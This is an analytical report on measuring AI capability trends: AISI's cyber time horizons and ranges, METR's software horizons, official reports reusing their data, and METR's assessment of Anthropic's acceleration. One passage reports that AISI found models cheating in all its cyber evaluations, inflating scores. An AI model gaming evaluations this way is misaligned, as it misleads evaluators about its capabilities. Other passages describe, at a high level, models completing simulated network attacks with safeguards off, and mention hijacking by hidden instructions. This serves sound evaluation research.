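Unlike the ECI, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber series does not use METR's results as an input. AISI uses its own tasks and experts and runs the models itself, so its series is a better check on METR's. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. But AISI calculated both figures, and they could have differed much more with a larger token limit or a different start date. The two series therefore support the claim that progress is fast more strongly than they support a doubling time of four to five months.

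### The narrow cyber suite

The suite consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag. The tasks cover web applications, cryptography, finding vulnerabilities, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). They leave out much of what a real attacker has to do, such as moving through a network.

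By July 2026 the full suite had 96 tasks. For comparisons over time, AISI uses 70 of them, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts by the experience a person would need:

- 18 for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for someone with about one to three years in the field
- 19 for someone with three to ten years
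- 8 for someone with more than ten years

Other AISI analyses use 71 or 78 tasks, so AISI's doubling times may not all come from the same version of the suite. When METR changed its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 shifted by about a month.

AISI uses METR's method to turn the results into time horizons. Its experts timed some of the tasks and estimated times for the rest, and the longest is 12 hours. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This means the model should succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

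That figure applies only to attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI keeps the limit low so it can compare new models with old ones. It acknowledges that both the limit and its use of a simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what models can do.

### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first estimated a doubling time of eight months at both the 50% and 80% levels. It published the 50% estimate that December and called it an upper bound on the doubling time. The published trend began in early 2023 and relied on expert estimates of task length.

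In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the 80% level, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. It describes this as an acceleration from its November estimate of eight months. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the November rate and 5.9-fold at the February rate. But the February estimate excludes the slower period before reasoning models, so some of the difference comes from the later start date. AISI would have to fit the same data from both start dates to show how much.

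The newer trend is based on few models, so AISI refitted it leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which suggests that no single model is responsible for the trend. This range is not a confidence interval. Every refit used the same tasks and human times, which are probably larger sources of uncertainty than the choice of models.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

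### A larger token limit gives a faster trend

In the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* returned to the token limit and found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month trend, the doubling time would be 4.7 / 1.6, or about 2.9 months. The larger limit also raised the longest 80% horizon from about two hours to 14 hours.

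A low token limit affects long tasks most, because they need more tokens and a model that runs out fails the task even if it would have succeeded with more. AISI compared the time each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's. In both sets, the tokens needed were roughly proportional to t^a, where t is the human time and a is between 0.7 and 1. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions.

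The tighter limit can therefore hide progress. If a new model could handle tasks twice as long but needed as many tokens per task as before, its measured horizon would rise by less than a factor of two. A model that only used fewer tokens would have a longer measured horizon under the limit without being able to solve anything new. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that newer models improved on several other benchmarks mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, while gains from using fewer tokens were less consistent. They recommend comparing models over the same wide range of token budgets.

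Tokens are not the only constraint, however. The budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, but the best horizon rose only sevenfold. If nothing else had limited models, the horizon would have risen between 20-fold (if a is 1) and 72-fold (if a is 0.7). Models may have lacked the ability to complete longer tasks, or the suite's tasks may have been too short to show longer horizons.

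The second possibility is a reason to treat the 14-hour figure with caution. The figure exceeds the 12-hour maximum that AISI gave for the suite in May, so it is an extrapolation. It also comes from a penalised fit, and METR's regularisation mistake showed that the size of such a penalty can affect the horizons estimated for the newest models.

The 60% figure is AISI's latest published estimate of how fast its cyber horizons are growing. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of AISI's later posts through late November gives a new doubling time.

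### AISI's fit to METR's results

AISI calculated the 4.2-month doubling time it gives for METR rather than taking it from a METR publication. It explains in a note that it fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons for frontier models from o1-preview onward. Adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time to four months.

The refit makes the two series more comparable, but only in some respects.

| Choice | AISI's cyber series | METR's results as AISI fitted them |
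|---|---|---|
| Success level | 80% | 80% |
| Start | Late 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 |
| Models in the trend | Frontier models | Frontier models, a slightly different selection |
| Shape of the trend | Exponential | Exponential |
| Tasks | Cyber | Software, machine learning and some cyber |
| Human times | AISI's experts | METR's contractors and staff |
| Test runs | AISI's | METR's |
| Token limit | 2.5 million | Set by METR, which checks that it was sufficient |

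Aligning the first four choices is sensible, because a gap caused by different start dates would not be evidence about the models. But it also removes some ways the two results could have differed. With other reasonable choices, the same data give quite different comparisons.

| Trend | Level | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% | From early 2023 | 8 months |
| METR, original tasks | 50% | From 2023 | 5.4 months |
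| AISI, 2.5 million tokens | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| METR, fitted by AISI | 80% | From o1-preview | 4.2 months |
| METR, TH1.1 | 50% | From 2024 | 2.9 months |
| AISI, 50 million tokens (rough conversion) | 80% | Past year | 2.9 months |

From 2023, the series were not close. AISI's figure of eight months is outside METR's 95% confidence interval for that period, 4.2 to 6.9 months, though AISI had called its figure an upper bound. From 2024, a reader could compare AISI's 4.7 months with METR's 2.9 and conclude that software skills were improving much faster than cyber skills. With the larger token limit, however, both figures are 2.9 months. Given so many defensible pairs, it is not very surprising that one matches to within half a month.

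The token limit is the hardest difference to justify in this comparison. METR tries to set its limits high enough that they don't affect the results, whereas AISI deliberately uses one low enough to affect them. A fairer comparison would use AISI's results at a higher limit, which would probably show cyber horizons growing faster than METR's software horizons.

The similarity of the two doubling times, 4.2 and 4.7 months, still rules out some errors. A faulty family of HCAST tasks or a scoring mistake by METR would not have affected AISI's runs, so if either had caused METR's fast trend since late 2024, there would be no reason to expect a similar trend in AISI's results.

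AISI and METR could also share other errors, because both rely on estimates for most of their longest tasks and both fit a curve that assumes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. That assumption may be a bigger problem at the 80% level. METR's 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter than its 50% ones, so o1-preview's would be about four to six minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's roughly an hour. Most of the doublings between them would then fall in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. AISI's figure of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also in that range, though cyber tasks may not have a flat stretch there.

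Cheating by models may be another source of error that both series share. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and METR's reviewers also have to correct scores for it. If newer models cheat more successfully and reviewers miss some cases, both trends will be too steep.

AISI concludes that the direction of change and the rapid growth are consistent across the models, methods and "independent data we examined". METR's results are the only outside data in the post. The conclusion is fair, because none of these errors is likely to make flat performance look like repeated doublings. A similar claim about the doubling time would be too strong, because AISI chose how to fit METR's results and both sets of horizons come from METR's method.

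METR also states on its website that it is partnering with the AI Security Institute (AISI), but does not describe the work. This is not evidence that either organisation has adjusted its results to suit the other. AISI did not need the partnership for its refit, because METR publishes its horizons and raw data.

### Overlapping skills

Even without any measurement error, the two series could rise together because many of their tasks require the same skills. To solve a reverse-engineering task, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess what it does, write a script to test the guess and fix the script when it fails. Debugging a program takes much the same work. AISI calls software engineering a related but broader set of skills.

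Part of the overlap exists because METR's suite also includes cyber tasks. Its published task family about breaking into a database, for instance, would fit easily among AISI's web tasks.

Developers also train models heavily on code, and the benefits probably carry over to security work. If so, the agreement between the series would reflect a real improvement, but both would be measuring the same one. It would provide little evidence about work that involves neither code nor a command line, and a reader who counted "software" and "cyber" as separate fields would overestimate how widely the trend applies.

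An analyst could partly test whether the cyber tasks in METR's suite explain the match by removing them from METR's public data, refitting the trend from o1-preview onward and comparing it with AISI's. If the doubling time stayed near 4.2 months, those tasks would not be responsible. The analyst could also fit the cyber tasks alone, though there may be too few for a precise result. Neither test would remove the influence of skills that ordinary programming shares with security work.

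Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of the two series diverging. It was far above AISI's trend, yet adding it to METR's results changed the doubling time in AISI's fit only from 4.2 months to four. The model may have been unusually good at cyber tasks, but METR had tested an early version and AISI a newer, stronger one, so the two results are not for quite the same model. GPT-5.5, the other model that broke AISI's trend, is not in METR's updates up to May 2026, so there was no METR result to compare.

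### Both suites run out of hard tasks

AISI and METR reached the limits of their suites at almost the same time. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added the early version of Mythos Preview to its chart. In a post the same month, AISI described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as being at the limit of what its narrow suite can measure.

To estimate a horizon, an analyst needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If a model solves every 12-hour task, curves with very different success rates at 20 or 40 hours can fit the data equally well. This is why AISI's error bars for the two models extend so far upward. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

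The same models exhausted both suites because both bodies test the leading models from the same few developers and depend on experts who can spend a day or so on a task but rarely several weeks. METR's suite extends further, with a longest task that takes people about 30 hours, but at a doubling time of four months, models go from 12 hours to 30 in only about five months.

Agreement between the two series about the newest models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement about the 2025 models, especially since few of the long tasks in either suite have recorded times. If both series seem to bend upward at Mythos Preview, progress may have accelerated, or both suites may have become less precise at the same point.

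### Cyber ranges

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which avoid the problem of human times. These are simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, and the score is how far it gets. The oldest range in AISI's published comparisons, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers and other hosts. The model starts with access to the network and must reach protected data. AISI estimates that the attack would take an expert about 20 hours, but the score does not use that estimate.

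The range results support the jump AISI saw on its narrow tasks. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A 10-hour task with an inaccurate completion time could have inflated the two models' horizons, but it could not have affected whether they completed the ranges.

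Ranges are much less useful for measuring pace. Each is a single chain of steps, so a small gain in reliability can produce a large jump in completed attacks. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of 32 steps in a row would complete 3% of attempts, while one with a 98% chance would complete 52%. The real effect is less extreme because a model can recover from mistakes. Counting the average number of steps completed reduces the problem, but some steps are far harder than others, so moving from step 10 to step 20 may not be the same gain as moving from 20 to 30.

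The newest result, from December 2026, has the same limitation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI took five months to build and secure the range, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

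Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short. The success rates therefore do not show which model is better, although GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper, at a median of $168 per successful run compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. This made the range somewhat easier than planned, but it does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, assuming it had the same access.

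AISI called the rate of progress since April 2026 "striking" and said it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. The ranges, which don't rely on METR's tasks, human times or curve, show a large advance over those months, but they cannot show whether cyber horizons were doubling every five months or every three.

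## Government and international reports that reuse others' data

UK AISI ran the models behind its cyber series itself, but official reports also contain results from other organisations. Some of these results are reprinted, and others are recomputed from those organisations' scores. Only recomputing can expose a mistake in the original analysis, and neither approach can expose a mistake in the scores.

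Two reports from the winter of 2025–26 combine new measurements and reused data in very different proportions. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, consists mostly of new measurements, but its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months was recomputed from existing data. The International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, takes its main capability trends from METR and Epoch, so its agreement with them is not evidence that the original results are right.

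### What UK AISI measured itself

The clearest new measurements are in biology and chemistry. The UK AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each subject and gave them to experts with PhDs or equivalent experience. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models began outscoring the biology experts in early 2024, and the institute now reports scores up to 60% above the expert level. Because the institute wrote the questions, a flaw in METR's tasks or Epoch's benchmarks could not have produced this result.

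UK AISI also found that AI models' success rate on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. Experts estimated how long these tasks take, but the result depends much less on their estimates than a time horizon does. A wrong estimate could put a task in the wrong group, but it could not create the rise if models from both years were tested on the same tasks.

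Other parts of the report use outside data or methods to varying degrees.

| Result in UK AISI's report | Outside input | What UK AISI did |
|---|---|---|
| Scores in biology and chemistry | None named | New measurement |
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete | METR's method | New measurement |
| Persuasiveness of larger and smaller models | Epoch's estimates of training compute for some closed models | New measurement, plotted partly against borrowed data |
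| Capability and resistance to attacks | GPQA, a public set of science questions | New comparison |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones | Artificial Analysis's index and METR's time horizons | Recomputation |
| Longer time horizons in other domains | METR's findings | Citation |

UK AISI doesn't name the models on its charts, so it is hard to compare its results with METR's model by model, and outsiders can't tell whether the same few releases account for a jump in both series. For some models from before 2025, UK AISI also tested a later version but plotted it at the original release date. If the later versions were better, the early points are too high, and UK AISI warns that it may therefore underestimate the pace of improvement.

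### How UK AISI calculated the lag of open models

Anyone can download an open model, but a closed one is available only through its developer or a partner. To estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones, the UK AI Security Institute took each leading closed model, found the first open model that scored at least as high, and counted the months between their release dates.

It estimated a lag of four months using version 2.2 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The index combines eight benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and work in several languages. The estimate was eight months using METR's 50% time horizons on HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA.

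It is slightly unclear whether UK AISI ran the models again for the first data set. In the main text, it attributes the estimate to external data, but in a caption it writes that "we measured" performance using Artificial Analysis's methodology. If it ran the models again, its four-month figure would be partly a replication of Artificial Analysis's scores. The safer reading is that it only recalculated the lag from existing scores, as the main text suggests.

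Some recent closed models have not yet been matched by an open model, and leaving them out makes the average lag look too short. Suppose three closed models came out in January, March and June. Open models matched the first after four months and the second after five, but none had matched the third by December. The average of the two completed lags is 4.5 months. If an open model matches the third after nine months, the average rises to six. UK AISI marks unmatched models on its Artificial Analysis chart but does not explain how they affect the headline figure.

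Gaps in testing have the opposite effect. METR had measured only 33 models on its original suite, so an untested open model may have matched a closed one earlier than METR's chart shows. This is probably why UK AISI calls its eight-month figure an upper bound, though it gives no reason.

UK AISI suggests two explanations for the difference between four months and eight. Developers that trail the leaders may train their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks, which would inflate open models' scores on Artificial Analysis's index. Open models may also have more trouble with long agentic tasks, and METR's suite contains many of these.

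Measurement error could also explain some of the difference. On METR's original tasks, horizons had doubled every 5.4 months since 2023, so four extra months of lag correspond to about a 1.7-fold difference in horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 on those tasks, with a 95% interval from 48 to 165 minutes, so a 1.7-fold error would be unremarkable for a single pair of models. Random errors should partly cancel over several pairs, but a scaffold that suited closed models better would lengthen every lag.

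UK AISI could test its two explanations with its own private questions. If open models trailed by about eight months on short questions that no developer had seen, training for public benchmarks would be the better explanation. If they trailed by four months on those questions and eight on long private tasks, task length would be the better explanation.

### Where the International AI Safety Report's trends come from

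Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. UK AISI shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and supplied nine of the 14 named staff. The British government owns the copyright, but the independent writing team had full discretion over the content.

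UK AISI's role as secretariat is therefore a weak reason to doubt the report's conclusions. It matters little for the trend charts, because most of their data came from outside both the institute and the writing team.

| Trend shown | Source of the data | What the report's writers did |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on four benchmarks in programming, mathematics and science, 2023–2025 | Epoch | Reprinted |
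| Length of software tasks that agents complete with 80% success | METR's original time-horizon paper | Reprinted |
| Best open and closed models on the ECI | Epoch | Reprinted |
| Scores on four cyber benchmarks | Four research papers | Combined in a new chart |
| Biology and chemistry scores compared with experts' | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Combined in a new chart |

Epoch is also the source of the report's charts of training compute and AI companies' revenue. The data for a chart of how often hidden instructions succeed in hijacking AI models come from a paper by Zou and colleagues. Anthropic cited that paper, and Bengio and colleagues then used the data and credited both, so readers can trace the data to their source.

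Some of these charts share data. Epoch's September 2026 list of ECI inputs includes all four benchmarks in the first chart: SWE-bench Verified, MATH, FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond. It also includes Cybench, one of the four cyber benchmarks. When the first chart and the ECI both rise, they are therefore partly showing the same improvement.

METR's chart and the ECI chart are more independent of each other. The ECI version that Bengio and colleagues used combined 39 benchmarks and probably predates the addition of METR's horizons to the index. If so, a fault in METR's tasks would not have affected both charts.

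A few of the writers also produce evidence of this kind. Anson Ho of Epoch is in the writing group, as is Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the paper behind one of the cyber benchmarks. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and such people know the data's weaknesses well, but it means the review was not wholly separate from the work under review.

The two official reports support each other in biology. UK AISI used its own private questions, while Bengio and colleagues compiled results that three developers had published on other tests. Both found that the best models match or exceed experts on many questions and troubleshooting tasks. This agreement makes it less likely that UK AISI's result came from questions that were too easy for models, although the developers have an interest in how their models appear. The reports agree on how models compare with experts, but they give no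 common estimate of how fast models are improving.

### An older version of METR's results

METR published Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January 2026, five days before the International AI Safety Report appeared, but the report uses the original version. It describes 170 tasks, the size of the old suite. It puts the longest tasks that models complete half the time at just over two hours in one chapter and 2.5 hours in another. Both figures are much closer to GPT-5's 138 minutes on the old tasks than to its 214 minutes on the new ones.

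A report that goes through several rounds of review could hardly have absorbed an update in five days. But its figures were low mainly because it left out the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, rather than because it used the old tasks. METR had already measured that model's horizon at 289 minutes on the old tasks, almost twice the 2.5 hours in the report, and the new tasks raised it only to 320 minutes. Measured in doublings, the missing model accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the gap between 2.5 hours and 320 minutes.

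The update did not change the report's doubling time of seven months, since METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019 barely moved. It matters more that the report describes this long-run figure as the current rate. METR's original paper had already found faster progress among models from 2024, and Time Horizon 1.1 gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. Projections differ greatly depending on which rate is used. The table starts from the report's figure of 30 minutes at 80% success, dates it to the end of 2025 and assumes eight-hour working days.

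| Doubling time | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 hours | 58 hours, or about 7 working days |
| 131 days | 24 hours, or 3 working days | 1,100 hours, or about 140 working days |

The first row agrees with the report's projection that agents could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The second row is a poor forecast because it assumes that 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons and extends a three-year trend by another four years. But it does show how much the report's projection depends on METR's choice of starting date, which agreement between the two documents cannot test.

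Writers can also introduce mistakes when they summarise someone else's data. In a technical supplement, Bengio and colleagues write that models with a 50% success rate at 2.5 hours fall below 25% at four hours. This does not fit METR's curve. They also give an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes. A curve that passes through 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 150 minutes has a slope of

β = ln 4 / ln(150 / 25) ≈ 0.77

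Its predicted success rate at 240 minutes is

p = σ(0.77 × ln(150 / 240)) ≈ 41%

Actual results on the few tasks that take about four hours could have been worse than the curve predicts, but the supplement gives no separate source for the lower figure. If the curve fell to 25% at four hours, the 80% horizon would be about 83 minutes, roughly three times the report's figure.

One passage of the report also describes the "complexity" of tasks as doubling every seven months, but METR's paper measures their length. Length and complexity are related, but tasks of similar length can differ greatly in difficulty.

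The report also gives inconsistent figures for how much the compute used in the largest training runs could grow by 2030. The figure is 125-fold in a summary box and roughly 3,000-fold in the main text. Compute that grows fivefold a year increases 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five, so the two figures may start from different dates.

### Six estimates from four sets of results

The lag of open models is a good case for checking how many measurements lie behind a set of published numbers. Bengio and colleagues focus on open-weight models, which people can download even if the developer keeps the training code and data private. They put the lag on the ECI at about one year in a caption and at less than one year in the text. Epoch's own estimates from the ECI were three months at first and four months later. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks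 alone.

| Estimate | Lag | Test results behind it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, December 2025 | 4 months | Artificial Analysis's index | Recomputation |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | Up to 8 months | METR's time horizons | Recomputation |
| Epoch, first estimate | 3 months | ECI | Analysis of its own index |
| Epoch, later estimate | 4 months | ECI | Analysis of its own index |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | About 1 year | ECI | Reprint of Epoch's data |
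| UK AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AISI's cyber tasks | New measurement |

The six estimates use four sets of test results. Both the shortest and the longest come from the ECI, so the range from three months to a year is weak evidence of how much results vary between tests. After its 2024 break, the ECI rose by 15.5 points a year. At that pace, a one-year lag would be about 15 points and a three-month lag about four. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain that difference, so the estimates must differ mainly in the dates they cover or in their interpretation of the gap.

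An analyst could reasonably measure the lag between open and closed models in several ways. One is to average the time that open models took to match each past record. Another is to find the age of the closed model that today's best open model equals. If a new closed model has just moved far ahead, the average will barely change, but the gap at the top of the chart will look much wider. A third way is to divide the gap in points by the pace of progress, though the result depends on the period over which that pace is measured. A gap of eight points is a lag of about a year at the old pace of 8.3 points a year and about six months at 15.5 points a year.

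One of the report's own examples suggests a shorter lag. Bengio and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. This is just one pair of models, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 with those benchmarks in mind, but a four-month gap is hard to reconcile with a typical lag of a year.

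The lag estimate also depends on the definition of an open model. UK AISI's chapter on open models reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers release the parameters, code and training process, and it uses that term in its lag estimate. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of most models called open source release only the weights. UK AISI's definition, applied strictly, would exclude these models and probably produce a longer lag, but its charts may use the term more loosely.

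Even four is a high estimate of the number of separate measurements. Artificial Analysis's index and the ECI both combine benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, so training open models for popular tests would affect both. METR's horizons have also become an input to the ECI, which could connect those two sources in more recent estimates. UK AISI's cyber tasks are the most separate, since the institute wrote them and ran the models, but they cover only one field.

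All four sources support a lag of months rather than several years, but they do not establish whether it is closer to four months or eight. The July estimate does not settle UK AISI's question about benchmark training and long tasks, because its range of four to seven months spans most of the difference between the two earlier figures.

### How a number loses its source

The International AI Safety Report's half-hour figure shows how a report can repeat a result without naming who measured it. In the chapter on current capabilities, Bengio and colleagues cite METR's paper when they write that models reach 80% success only on tasks as short as about 25 minutes. The next chapter gives the figure as 30 minutes at around 80%, again with a citation. According to the list of key developments near the front of the report, agents can now "reliably" complete some tasks of about half an hour, up from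 under ten minutes a year earlier. That list does not name METR or mention the 80% success rate.

The change from 80% to "reliably" matters as much as the missing name. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time fails one time in five, which Bengio and colleagues later warn is probably too often for many professional uses. A journalist who read only the front pages would miss the warning and could reasonably credit the half-hour figure to the report. If another writer then cited both METR and that article, one measurement would appear to have two sources. Only a search through later citations could show how often this has happened.

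The summary of UK AISI's report similarly attributes its lag estimate of four to eight months to "external data" without naming the sources. The chapter on open models identifies them as Artificial Analysis and METR. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the whole report as bringing together two years of government-led testing and does not mention outside data. That description fits most of the report, but a reader who applied it to the lag estimate would mistake a recomputation of outside data for a government measurement.

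Forecasts can also share a source without readers noticing. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, worked with Bengio and colleagues to include its four scenarios for AI in 2030 in the International AI Safety Report. METR's time-horizon paper is one of two sources for what models can do in the scenario where progress stalls. Anyone who treats METR, the OECD and the International AI Safety Report as three separate sources on task length is therefore counting METR's data more than once.

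### The case for reports that reuse data

Reusing others' data does not make these reports misleading if readers use them as intended. Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have replicated METR's or Epoch's results, and they call reviews such as theirs static snapshots of a fast-moving field. They choose evidence, check it and explain it to people who will not read the original papers. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and the advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then reviewed a combined version.

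Bengio and colleagues add context that METR's time-horizon chart lacks on its own. They explain that METR's tasks leave out incomplete information, limited resources and coordination between agents, so the trend may overstate progress in real software work. They also describe a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, even though the programmers thought the tools had made them faster. METR also ran that trial, so their report's evidence for fast progress and some of its strongest evidence for caution came from the same organisation.

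Recomputing results from others' data can add new findings as well as explanation. UK AISI applied one definition of lag to two sets of scores, got answers that differed by a factor of two, and offered testable explanations for the difference. Such comparisons are useful even though they inherit any errors in the scores.

Reviewers are best at finding problems that are visible in a paper, such as a claim that goes beyond its data or a missing limitation. They are much less likely to find a fault in the code or the task scoring. For example, it took someone working directly with the model fits to find METR's regularisation mistake. METR reported the mistake in March 2026, about a month after the International AI Safety Report had reprinted METR's chart.

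## METR's assessment of Anthropic, built on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. The main published evidence is METR's analysis of scores that Anthropic supplied, rather than results from METR's own tests. The scores are on an index that Anthropic calculates with Epoch's method and partly with Epoch's data. The estimate is therefore a useful outside check on how Anthropic interprets its scores, but any fault in the scores would carry over into the estimate.

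### Anthropic's version of the index

METR calls Anthropic's version of the index the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, which combines their results with Epoch's public data.

Few scores connect the two sets, so an AECI of 150 is not equivalent to an ECI of 150. Suppose only three models had been tested on both sets, and one of them scored unusually high on the internal tests. Those tests would seem easier than they are, and models tested mainly on them would get scores that were too low. One odd result would matter less if more models had been tested on both sets.

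Questions in internal tests are less likely to leak into training data, and Anthropic can add harder ones as its models improve. But outsiders cannot inspect the tests, and Anthropic both chooses them and trains the models they measure.

### The slope ratio

Anthropic uses the AECI to look for acceleration. It fits one straight line to its best scores before a chosen date and another to its best scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one:

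R = b₂ / b₁

Suppose the company's best score was 120 in October 2023, 140 in October 2025 and 159 in October 2026. The score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, so R is 1.9. Because the units cancel, a slope ratio from the AECI can be compared with one from the ECI, even though the scores cannot.

An error that stretches only part of the scale does not cancel. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, halving the slope of the hard benchmark moved C from 170 to 190. If the models had come out a year apart, the first yearly gain would have stayed at 20 points while the second rose from 20 to 40. R would have doubled from 1 to 2 with the same test results. Sparse links between benchmarks make such errors harder to notice.

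R also depends on where the analyst puts the break. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it tried several dates:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the steeper slope is essentially one jump between two models. Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only about one point above the old trend. It did not directly affect the ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that set a new record, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview.

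Anthropic's later estimates were more moderate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 times from the Haiku 5.5 card.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team's size at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

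In long passages quoted by thezvi, METR describes what Anthropic supplied. METR saw benchmark scores and AECI values for unreleased models, and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount. Anthropic also shared counts of code changes, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents about research AI had done on its own. METR interviewed about 15 key staff members. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

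Two Anthropic researchers met frequently with METR's team, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. Their help probably prevented misunderstandings of complicated internal data, but it also meant METR learned about the data partly from people who had already interpreted it.

In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted information. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers cannot weigh those interpretations themselves and must rely on METR's judgement.

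### What METR calculated and what it judged

METR's public findings combine several kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Evidence | What METR did |
|---|---|---|
| The AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's scores, including unreleased models | Estimated the change in pace |
| One indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times | Anthropic's private risk report | Recalculated the figure |
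| Models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising | All the evidence the team saw | Made a judgement |
| AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration | Data, interviews and redacted evidence | Made a judgement |
| Staff feel about 12 times as productive with AI | Informal Slack polls and interviews | Reported it as very weak evidence |

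None of these findings is a measurement in the way that METR's time horizons are, with METR running the models on its own tasks.

METR's figure of 1.9 is an update of Anthropic's 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The models were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Both figures use the AECI, and the difference between them is small compared with METR's interval, so they are close to a single measurement.

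thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could see a one-off jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend, if their scores are accurate.

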